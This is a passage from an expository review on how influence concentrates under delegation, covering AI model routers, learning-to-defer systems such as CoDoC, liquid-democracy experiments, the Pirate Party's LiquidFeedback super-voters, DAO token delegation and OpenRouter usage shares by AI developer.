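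A router could also break near-ties in favor of the model it has used least. The leading methods in Lu and colleagues' tests chose different models with little effect on accuracy, so an operator could probably limit any one model's share without losing much accuracy. This would work only among good models. OrcaRouter spread its questions over 96 models, far more than any other router, and was by far the least accurate.

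Benchmarks measure accuracy and cost, not this kind of diversity, so a system that depends entirely on one model scores the same as one that could keep working if that model failed or its provider raised prices. Benchmark results are also a poor guide to how often each model would be used in practice, because that depends on the questions people ask. Wang and colleagues gave all eight categories equal weight, used only English questions, and tested each question on its own. Testing questions separately leaves out the extra cost of changing models in a long conversation, where the new model has to process everything that came before.

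The pool of models also changes faster than most benchmarks do. Wang and colleagues assembled 20 leading models in early June 2026 and added six new ones in mid-August. The six included both models in the best pair, Flash and Opus 5, so that pair had changed completely in little more than two months. A router trained in June would have had no record for either model, and could not have used them sensibly until someone tested both on graded questions or let the router try them on live ones.

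Tests on stored answers also cannot measure how routing affects later choices. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenRouter's automatic router picks the models that its users called most often for similar tasks during the previous seven days. If those counts include the router's own calls, a popular model will receive more questions because it is popular, which keeps its count high the following week. Different models could then lead in different domains even if none of them is the best model for its domain.

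## Controlled experiments on handing decisions to people or AI

A router chooses an advisor for the user. In many other settings, people choose their own advisor, for example by passing their vote to someone better informed. Sometimes an algorithm decides whether an AI model or a person should handle a case. Experiments on these choices test whether decisions go to the right advisor and how much influence that advisor gains.

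### Delegating to a known expert

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, ran two experiments on delegated voting. In the first, 300 participants, mainly students, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. The computer gave each participant a hint and the probability that it was right. One person in five was an expert, whose hint was right 70% of the time, and everyone knew this. Non-experts' hints were right between 50% and 70% of the time, and only the recipient of each hint knew its exact accuracy. In some rounds non-experts could delegate their vote to an expert, chosen at random if there were several. In others they could abstain.

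The table shows how often the group would be right if everyone used each option as well as possible.

| Rule | Five people, one expert | Fifteen people, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% (22% of non-experts delegate) | 84.3% (16% delegate) |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% (40% abstain) | 84.9% (40% abstain) |

Delegation can help, but only if people use it sparingly. Suppose one of the four non-experts in a group of five delegates to the expert. The expert then has two of the five votes and needs only one of the other three voters to agree. This is close to ideal, because under the log-odds rule someone who is right 70% of the time deserves about twice the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. If a second person delegates, the expert has three votes and decides alone, so the group is right only 70% of the time, even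 though the effective number of advisors, calculated from the votes, is still 2.3. At the best delegation rate, the expert would decide alone in about 20% of rounds, and at twice that rate, in 58%.

Participants delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained at close to the best rates. Delegation did worse than voting by everyone in three of four comparisons, while abstention did at least as well in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because the rules usually led to the same decision.

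The researchers therefore resampled their data to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment, and looked only at the decisions on which the two rules being compared disagreed. Voting by everyone was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulations for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15. The 70% varied between the two versions of the experiment, from 85% in one to 55% in the other. Voting by everyone was right more often than abstention in only 44% of the simulations for groups of five and 31% for groups of 15. Resampling adds no information to the original rounds, so this is modest evidence.

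The second experiment avoided exact probabilities. On each task, 550 online participants watched 300 moving dots for one second and said whether a small fraction of the dots was drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group who had been most accurate on the previous 40 tasks. Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and more than twice as common in groups of five. When the rules disagreed, voting by everyone beat delegation in 87% of simulations for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for the only group of 125.

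Participants judged their own accuracy well on average but overestimated the experts' accuracy. On the easier version of the task, they thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the experts were actually right 63% of the time and non-experts 58%. Each expert would have deserved about 2.8 times the weight of a typical non-expert if the 71% estimate had been correct, but actually deserved only about 1.6 times.

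People delegated more than they abstained even after the researchers controlled for these beliefs, so the beliefs don't explain the difference. Mooers and colleagues suspect that people who can delegate compare themselves only with the expert and forget that others may delegate too, while deciding whether to abstain makes them think about who will still be voting. One result from the first experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Participants in groups of five whose hints were at least 65% accurate delegated 37% of the time but abstained only 9% of the time.

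Abstention also concentrates influence less than delegation does, because everyone who still votes has one vote. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) compares such methods in theory, assuming that all voters know exactly how likely they are to be right. Strnad finds that partial abstention is a strong method, while delegation has inherent weaknesses. Under partial abstention, people who hold many votes can cast only some of them, choosing a number that suits the strength of the evidence.

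### Delegating one subject at a time

Mooers and colleagues told participants who the experts were, so their experiments tested how much people delegate rather than whether they can find the right person. In spring 2022, Revel, Halpern and colleagues tested whether people can find the right person, in a study reported in *Liquid Democracy in Practice*. Their 101 participants came from six existing groups, including a sports team, a research group and two university classes. The tasks covered five domains: landmarks, film music, English idioms, sports forecasts and following a ball hidden under cups.

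For each subject, participants read a description and then chose either to answer the questions themselves or to name another member of the group as their delegate. At the end, they also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting by the same people.

Participants delegated 28% of the time. Those who delegated were on average about eight percentage points less accurate than those who answered for themselves, and about six points less accurate than the people who received delegations. On idioms, recipients were 17 points more accurate than the people who delegated to them. On sports forecasts, recipients were only four points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they were 25 points more confident. People may therefore have mistaken confidence for knowledge. But the researchers asked about confidence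 only after participants had decided whether to delegate, and that decision may have affected how confident they said they were.

Delegation raised the share of correct votes in all six groups. The gain ranged from 0.4 points in a class whose members mostly did not know each other outside class to 3.5 points in a financial association whose members shared professional interests. The groups were too small for these gains to be statistically significant.

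A higher share of correct votes also doesn't guarantee better group decisions. In Mooers and colleagues' group of five, the average vote is right 62% of the time when everyone votes. If everyone delegates to the expert, this rises to 70%, but the accuracy of the group's decisions falls slightly, from 71.7% to 70%. That change would be an eight-point improvement on Revel and colleagues' measure.

Influence stayed fairly dispersed in their experiments, with only about 1% of those who voted receiving five or more delegations. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments of the same kind, with 168 participants and 15 subjects. People delegated 47% of the time, ranging from 22% to 80% by subject. Less competent people delegated more, but the correlation between competence and delegation was only −0.17. The number of people who together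 controlled half the votes was roughly the square root of the group's size, or about seven people in a group of 50.

These results support the assumptions behind the more favorable theory of fluid democracy, in which people choose varied delegates and tend to favor competent ones. The exception was one of the 32 combinations of group and subject, in which one participant received more than half the votes. Mooers and colleagues report that delegation did not make the answers significantly more accurate than having everyone vote.

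Part of the contrast between the two sets of experiments comes from their rules. Mooers and colleagues allowed only a fifth of each group to receive votes, while Berinsky, Revel and their coauthors let people choose anyone. Letting people choose anyone gives influence more ways to spread, but they have to find the good advisors themselves.

Neither design gave delegates much chance to build lasting power. In the prize experiment, the computer chose new experts at random every round. In the subject experiments, delegates gained no money or office from the votes they received, and could not use a reputation in one subject to win followers in another. The questions also had answers the researchers could check. A delegate who decides budgets or appointments may keep followers for years without anyone finding out whether the decisions were right.

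### Teaching a model to pass on cases

In learning to defer, an algorithm decides whether an AI model should answer a question or pass it to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits David Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018. The algorithm has to compare the model with the person on each case and allow for the cost of the person's time. It should not pass on every case that is difficult for the model, because the same cases may be even harder for a person.

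Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and asking a doctor adds a loss of 0.1. On one kind of scan, the doctor is right 95% of the time, so the expected loss from deferring is 0.05 + 0.1, or 0.15. If the model is right 90% of the time, its expected loss is 0.10 and it should answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, its expected loss is 0.20 and it should defer. The doctor is more accurate in both cases, but the improvement is large enough to justify asking only in the second.

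A well-known medical example is CoDoC, which a Google team led by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it. For each past case, it needs the model's score for how likely disease is, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to learn at which scores the model is more reliable than clinicians. If the model does best at very low and very high scores, for instance, CoDoC accepts its answers there and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

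The researchers tested CoDoC on records from breast cancer screening in the UK, where two clinicians normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, whether deferral helped depended partly on the AI model, and CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial systems.

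The CoDoC evaluation replayed recorded decisions by clinicians who had read the scans as part of their normal work. If clinicians saw only the cases the model passed to them, they would face a harder mix and might perform differently. They could also lose practice on ordinary scans. Either change would make the accuracies CoDoC had learned out of date.

### Several experts, and experts who are not always there

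With several experts, the algorithm must also choose who gets each deferred case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a way to do this without training a new model to make the choice. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a list of plausible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. If several answers remain, the algorithm picks the expert who is best at telling those answers apart. If the list contains cat and dog, for example, someone who rarely confuses the two is a better choice than someone with a higher overall score who often does.

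Training one system both to answer and to defer to experts can go wrong when many experts are right at once. A common method treats each expert as an extra possible answer. If the model is fully confident that a photo shows a cat, and five experts would agree, there are six right choices. When there is no penalty for asking an expert, training pushes the system towards giving each choice an equal score, so its score for "cat" falls to about 17% even though the answer is not in doubt. Adding good experts can therefore weaken what the model learns about the photos.

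*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) trains the two parts separately to avoid this. The researchers tested the method on 10,000 images labeled by 2,571 online workers, using 6,000 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 for the final test. The method's accuracy stayed stable with these real and often correlated answers. But the researchers drew a fresh sample of workers' answers for each image, so "expert 1" was not the same person throughout. The test therefore shows that the method can cope with human errors, but not whether an algorithm finds the person who knows most about a particular kind of image.

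Real experts also go off shift, get tired and work at a limited speed. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a system that keeps learning under these conditions. For each case, the system sees which experts are available, then either answers the case itself or picks one of them. It learns only whether its choice was right and what it cost. This is the sleeping-experts problem with bandit feedback, except that the system can also answer and uses the features of each case to choose. It explores by occasionally choosing at random.

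Dang and colleagues compare the system with the best fixed rule that scores each option by a weighted sum of the case's features. Under certain technical conditions, the regret after T cases is at most of order T^(2/3), or √T when the scores satisfy a further condition. For a million cases, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. But the bound also grows with the 3/2 power of the number of options. With 13 options (ten possible answers and three experts), that factor is about 47, so the first bound guarantees little even after a million cases. In tests on artificial and real data, the system did learn to defer selectively as the experts' availability and reliability changed.

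Limits on experts' time can also keep one person from receiving every case. DeCCaF, a 2024 algorithm, assigns cases based on each expert's capacity and how serious each type of error is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers language models working with human experts who can become overloaded and whose answers arrive late and only for some cases. When an expert is busy, the best alternative may be a less accurate colleague who is free. This spreads the work among the human experts, but limiting their capacity does not prevent the AI model from taking most of the cases.

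### When a person and an AI system do better together

Learning to defer assumes that a person and a model together can do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone checked how often this happens in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations did better than people alone, so an AI system could help its users even when it would have done better without them. According to MIT Sloan, the most promising cases were tasks in which people outperformed AI and tasks that involved creating content.

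In one task from the analysis, people identified birds correctly in 81% of images and the AI system in 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI system with 73%. Together they reached only 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer from the AI system. If people and the AI system had made their errors independently, someone who always knew which to trust could have reached about 95% on birds and 88% on reviews. The people who identified birds well were probably also better at recognizing when the AI system was wrong.

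People usually made the final decision in these experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI beforehand. The poor average result is therefore stronger evidence about people's ability to judge AI advice than about algorithms that assign each case to the better advisor.

The systems are also old, since the analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, including the difficult diagnoses on which MAI-DxO beat generalist physicians. If the pattern in the older studies still holds, letting people overrule AI on those tasks will often reduce accuracy.

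A less accurate advisor can still improve a group if it makes different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Accuracy improved when one AI model was added to a group of people or one person to a group of AI models.

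This study pooled several diagnoses of the same case, whereas learning to defer gives the case to one advisor. Pooling takes more work because people have to examine cases that an AI system could have handled alone, so CoDoC's saving of two thirds of clinicians' time would largely disappear. But several advisors keep some influence over each diagnosis, and they continue to build track records on the kinds of case that a deferral system would have stopped sending them.

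## Records of delegation in parties, online organisations and AI use

Delegates in the experiments gained no lasting power from the votes they received. Some political parties and online organizations have for years made real decisions using fluid democracy, also called liquid democracy. Members vote themselves or pass their vote to a delegate, and can take it back at any time. Records from these groups show how much influence the most popular delegates gained.

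### The Pirate Party's super-voters

LiquidFeedback is free software for liquid democracy. Members can delegate their vote on everything, on one policy area or on one issue, and the most specific delegation applies. Suppose a member names Anna for everything, Ben for environmental policy and Carla for a proposal on wind turbines. Carla then casts the member's vote on the turbines, Ben on other environmental issues, and Anna on the rest. If the member votes on an issue directly, the software suspends the delegation for that vote only.

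Germany's Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010 to find out what its members thought and to develop its program. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyzes the party's records from August 2010 to November 2013. The records cover 13,836 registered users, 14,964 delegations, and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals in 22 policy areas.

Most members received no delegations, while 38 "super-voters" had more than 100. Delegations became more unequally distributed over the period. The super-voters were controversial. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites a report in the magazine *Der Spiegel* that one member's vote was "like a decree", although he held no party office. After a debate about whether the system was democratic, many members stopped using it.

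Large blocs of votes mattered because turnout was low. The totals average about 77 votes per proposal, so a member with 100 delegations could outweigh everyone else on an average proposal if the others had none. Many results were also close to the threshold, which was typically two thirds. Members approved about 71% of the proposals they voted on. If 55 of 77 votes are in favor, for example, six more votes against would defeat the proposal. Kling and colleagues found that super-voters could decide results more often than two standard measures of voting power predicted. Those measures assume that members are as likely to reject a proposal as to approve it.

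Super-voters rarely used this power. When Kling and colleagues recounted the votes without delegations, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. Members who could have decided a vote alone reversed the result only about a third of the time, and members with many delegations sided with the majority more often than others. The researchers suggest that public voting and the threat of losing delegations restrained them, but warn that this restraint might not last.

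The 84.9% figure still means that delegations changed about 15% of the results, or nearly 1,000 proposals if it covers all 6,517. The recount assumes that everyone who delegated would otherwise not have voted, but some would have. It also covers only the final votes. A proposal first had to attract enough supporters, and *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) explains that LiquidFeedback also counts delegated weight when members support and discuss proposals. A super-voter could therefore help decide which proposals reached a vote, and the recount would miss that influence.

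### Did delegating by area spread influence?

The Pirate Party let members delegate to different people in different areas, which might spread influence, but the published analysis doesn't show whether it did. For each issue, Kling and colleagues added up the delegations that members had made at all three levels. If 100 members name the same person for everything, that person has 101 votes in all 22 areas. If they instead agree on a different person for each area, 22 people share the influence, but the distribution of votes on any single issue is the same, with one person holding 101.

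According to Kling and colleagues, two members could delegate to each other only in different areas or on different issues, for example one on the environment and the other on education. The proportion of delegations that were mutual fell over time, as more went to super-voters who did not delegate back. This suggests that exchanges of trust between people with different expertise became less typical. The evidence about delegation by area is indirect, however, because members could also delegate by area without any exchange.

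Members' reasons for choosing a delegate may also have led them to choose the same people across different areas. Before delegating, members had agreed with their future delegate on 61% of proposals, compared with 51% for two random members, so shared opinions explain only part of the choice. Delegates were also unusually active, with a median of 64 votes, compared with 42 for members who had delegated at least once and 8 for all voters. If members mainly chose people they often saw on the platform, a few very active people could have become favorites in many areas without special knowledge of any of those areas.

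LiquidFeedback stores the level of each delegation, so someone with the party's data could test this by calculating each member's share of the votes in every area and comparing the effective number of voters within areas with the number across all 22 areas. Repeating the calculation with only the general delegations would show how much the specific ones changed the result. In October 2026, Grossi and Nitsche wrote that the field still lacked theoretical models that deal adequately with delegation by domain.

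### Potential and expected weight

Grossi and Nitsche argue that simply counting delegations exaggerates the power of delegates at the end of long chains. Anyone along a chain may decide to vote, and then keeps their own vote and all those they have received. The researchers therefore distinguish a delegate's potential weight, which assumes that nobody else in the chain votes, from the expected weight. If every member votes directly with probability p, the expected weight is

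1 + Σ (1 − p)^d

where the sum runs over everyone whose delegations lead to this delegate, and d is the number of steps between them. With p = 0.5, each additional step halves the chance that a vote arrives. Someone at the end of a single chain of 10,000 people has a potential weight of 10,001 but an expected weight of only about 2. If the same 10,000 people delegate directly, the expected weight is 5,001.

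On this view, lasting power comes mainly from direct delegations, and letting people pass on the votes they receive can even help to limit it, because a ban on long chains may encourage members to delegate directly to the most popular person. Nitsche is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote a 2014 book on the principles of LiquidFeedback, but anyone can check the calculation.

The result depends heavily on p, as Grossi and Nitsche's figures show. At the end of a very long chain, the expected weight approaches 1/p, which is 2 when half of the members vote and 100 when 1% do. With 10,000 direct delegations and p = 1%, the expected weight is 9,901, almost the full potential weight.

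In the Pirate Party, the median member who had delegated at least once voted on 42 of the 3,565 issues, or 1.2%. Many members joined late or left early, so this figure understates how active they were while on the platform. But even if they voted on 10% of issues, 90% of direct delegations and 81% of two-step delegations would take effect on a typical issue. Measuring super-voters by expected weight would therefore have made them look only slightly less powerful.

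Participation also varies with the issue, and Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that their simple formula leaves this out. Members are more likely to vote directly when a decision is important to them, which reduces a popular delegate's voting weight. The delegate keeps nearly all of that weight on obscure issues that few people follow.

### How much concentration can accuracy bear?

Some concentration of votes is acceptable on questions with a right answer if delegation makes the average vote more accurate. In the theory of Halpern and colleagues, delegation does no harm in a large group if it raises average competence by a fixed amount and the largest delegate's share of the votes becomes negligible as the group grows.

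The effective number of voters gives a rough idea of the limit. If each person has a share s of the votes and their errors are independent, the variance of the proportion of correct votes is the sum of s² × p(1 − p), where p is now each person's chance of being right. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the standard deviation is at most

1 / (2 × √effective number)

With an effective number of 100, that is at most five percentage points. With 25, it is at most ten.

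Suppose 1,000 people are each right 55% of the time. If they all vote, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose delegation raises the average accuracy of the votes to 60%, but leaves only 25 people voting, each with equal weight. Their majority is right only about 85% of the time. To match direct voting, delegation would have to leave about 240 people with equal weight, so in this example votes can be concentrated in about a quarter of the group without making the majority less accurate.

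Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so this calculation applies to only some of the Pirate Party's decisions. Concentrated voting power can cause other problems when there is no agreed answer. Gölz and colleagues point out that super-voters may be attractive targets for bribery, and that a few of them might find it easier to make private deals than to persuade other members in public.

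### Limiting the largest delegate

The most obvious remedy is to cap the number of votes one person can cast. Gölz and colleagues repeat an objection from the book that Nitsche co-wrote, which is that members can get around a cap by copying their favorite delegate's vote. This moves the delegate's influence outside the system and makes it harder to see. But copying takes some effort on every vote, so a cap would probably still reduce the delegate's influence.

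Gölz and colleagues propose letting members name two people they trust and having the software choose between them. In the simplest version, the software follows each option to the person who would finally cast the vote and picks whoever has fewer votes so far.

They studied this in a model where members join one at a time and delegate with a fixed probability to people who joined earlier. If members choose at random and name one person each, the largest delegate's weight grows at least as fast as some power of the number of members. If they name two, it grows only like

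log₂(ln(number of members))

plus an amount that stays bounded. Going from 10,000 members to a million adds only about 0.6 to this expression. Having two options helps so much because a delegate who is already ahead receives another vote only when the alternative is at least as heavily loaded.

Members of real organizations tend to favor people who are already popular. Gölz and colleagues simulated this with up to 5,000 members, making a person's chance of being named proportional to their existing popularity. Letting each member name two possible delegates still greatly reduced the largest number of votes held by any one delegate. Allowing a third name added little, and the method helped even when only some members named two people. But when popularity mattered much more, nearly everyone named the same person twice and the advantage disappeared. The researchers had no data from real votes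 in which members could name several delegates, so these results come only from proofs and simulations.

The proposal resembles a router that chooses the AI model it has used least when several are nearly tied. The proposal should reduce accuracy only slightly if members trust both delegates about equally. If applied to each policy area separately, it would limit the largest weight on any issue, but the same few people could still have the most weight in most areas. To prevent that, the software would also have to consider a delegate's weight in other areas.

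### Delegated tokens in blockchain organizations

Blockchain organizations, often called decentralized autonomous organizations or DAOs, provide more recent records of delegation, with a great deal of money at stake. Members hold digital tokens that carry votes, which they can delegate to someone else. Across 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals, holders delegated an average of 17% of voting tokens. The delegated tokens were concentrated among the most popular delegates.

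As in the Pirate Party, people who voted more often received more delegations. Smaller holders were more likely to delegate, perhaps because one small holder has little effect on a result and may not think the proposal worth studying. Creating websites to coordinate delegation increased both delegation and voting, but participation was still low among both delegates and other voters.

When turnout is low, a delegate can have far more influence than their share of all tokens. Suppose one delegate holds a fifth of the 17% of tokens that are delegated, or 3.4% of all tokens. If only 10% of all tokens are used in a vote, including the delegate's, the delegate casts about a third of the votes.

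One token usually carries one vote, so larger holders have more influence even before anyone delegates. Delegation could make influence more equal if many small holders delegated to someone who could then compete with the largest owner. A fair assessment would compare the effective number of voters before and after delegation, rather than only counting the tokens delegated to the leading delegates.

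These organizations are also a poor test of trust by domain. The standard token software on Ethereum lets each account name one delegate, who receives its votes on every proposal. A holder can divide tokens among several accounts and name a different delegate for each, but each delegate then gets part of the holder's vote on every subject. The 17% is therefore probably mostly general delegation, and the clumping may be partly because holders cannot delegate by subject.

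### Which AI developers lead in which tasks

People who choose an AI model also hand over part of a task, and they can easily pick a different model for each kind of work. OpenRouter, whose automatic router did poorly in the audit by Wang and colleagues, is a service that sells access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025) analyzed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Users had chosen the models themselves, so the records mainly show people's choices.

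In the second half of 2025, people used different developers' models for quite different purposes, as the table shows.

| Developer | Main uses, as a share of its tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, more than 80% together |
| xAI | Programming, often more than 80% until late November |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, about 29% each by late 2025 |
| Qwen | Programming, 40–60% |
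| Google | Programming about 18%, science about 10%, law and policy about 5% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often more than two thirds |

These figures describe each developer's customers and don't directly show who leads in each task. For programming, Aubakirova and colleagues also give shares of spending. Anthropic received about 60%, Google 15% and OpenAI 8%, leaving 17% for other developers. The effective number of developers is between 2.4 and 2.6, depending on how the others divided the 17%.

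Overall use was more dispersed. In a 2025 OpenRouter ranking, xAI had 28.6% of all tokens, Google 19.6%, Anthropic 13.2% and OpenAI 9.5%, and many others had smaller shares. The effective number of developers was about 6.3. Strong leaders in individual tasks and less concentration overall are what one would expect if people trust different developers for different tasks.

The comparison is inexact because the programming figures measure spending and the overall figures measure tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues report that a million tokens cost users about $1.94 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 with one of DeepSeek's models. Measuring by spending therefore gives Claude about five times as much weight as the DeepSeek model for the same number of tokens.

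The programming figures also exclude xAI, which gave away access for part of the period. If about 80% of xAI's tokens in the 2025 ranking were for programming, those programming tokens made up 23% of all tokens on the platform. Anthropic's share across all tasks was 13%, so xAI would have led programming by tokens. Excluding xAI from the overall ranking too gives an effective number of about 6.6, so its exclusion doesn't explain why programming looks more concentrated.

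For roleplay, the study reports shares for groups of developers instead of single companies. In May 2025, closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, had about 70% of roleplay tokens. By late 2025 they had about 42%, while open models from outside China had 43%. This would leave about 15% for Chinese open models, but a caption in the same study describes open-model use as roughly evenly divided between Chinese and other developers. These figures are too inconsistent to give a reliable effective number for roleplay. The study does show that Anthropic's lead in programming did not carry over to roleplay, which was only a very small part of its use.

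Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. When one task grows this much, the developer whose models lead in it gains overall influence, even if nobody changes which model they trust for any task.

### A new leader within a year

Newer figures show a different leader but a similar level of concentration. According to OpenRouter, in the week beginning November 2, 2026, DeepSeek received 31.8% of text requests, OpenAI 19.3% and, apparently, Google 13.6%. Anthropic had 5.8%. The effective number of developers, calculated from OpenRouter's figures, was about 5.8, down from about 6.1 two weeks earlier, when DeepSeek had 26.5%.

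xAI, which led the 2025 ranking, seems to have dropped out of the nine largest developers, which would put its share at no more than 2.3%. The end of free access may explain part of this. The older ranking counts tokens and the newer one requests, but the change is too large for that difference to explain it. In the Pirate Party, by contrast, delegations became steadily more concentrated. Customers on OpenRouter can switch models easily and new ones appear all the time, so a large share in one year doesn't guarantee a large share in the next.

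Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first used a model, and found that about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. The researchers think these early users had found the first model that could do a particular job, and then built their systems around it. If so, a developer may keep some of its influence after a better model arrives, because users would have to rebuild their systems to switch. A specialist algorithm, by contrast, would shift weight to the newer model once that model had a better record.

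### Counting models or owners

Counting models separately can make influence look more dispersed than it is. In OpenRouter's November ranking, the ten most-used models processed about 136 trillion tokens in a week. The top two, both from DeepSeek, processed 55.4 trillion and 17.5 trillion.

| Unit counted | Largest share of the ten models' tokens | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 4.6 |
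| Owner | 54% | 3.1 |

The count by owner matters more if the concern is that one company could change its prices, withdraw its models or alter how they answer. Even 3.1 may be too high, because the developer of one of the ten models, Crouton Alpha, has not revealed its name. If it is DeepSeek, the count falls to 2.8. The table covers only the top ten models, so its figures are lower than those for all requests.

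Grouping models by owner can also mislead. A company that downloads a model with open weights can run it on its own computers, and the original developer cannot then withdraw it or raise the price, but the copies still share the original's mistakes.

### What one platform can show

OpenRouter's *Best AI Models for Coding, Ranked by Real Usage* and *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* both rank models by their total use for all purposes, so they are not evidence of trust by domain. In December 2026, the two lists had the same three models at the top, in the same order. Because the lists share a single global ranking, this match is not evidence that one developer leads in both domains, and readers cannot use the lists to tell which model people prefer for either task.

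The task figures in the 2025 study are better but still approximate. An automatic classifier sorted about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers did not see the text and could not check the categories. They worked for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, so outsiders may reasonably want to confirm their conclusion that the market is diverse.

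Tokens are an imperfect unit as well. OpenRouter relies on each provider's own way of dividing text into tokens, so a million tokens from one developer may represent more text than a million from another. Some models also write longer answers to the same question. Counting requests avoids these problems but gives a one-line question the same weight as a long programming task. One large customer can also shift the totals, as in May 2025, when a single account caused a visible jump in the use of models that call other software tools.

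A larger limitation is that the rankings cover only what passes through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* explains that they leave out private requests and anything people send directly to a developer, such as by using ChatGPT on OpenAI's website. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* adds that they miss models run on people's own computers, including many small models. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they probably spread their use more widely than people who subscribe to one company's product. For the public as a whole, the effective number of developers could be much lower than 5.8.
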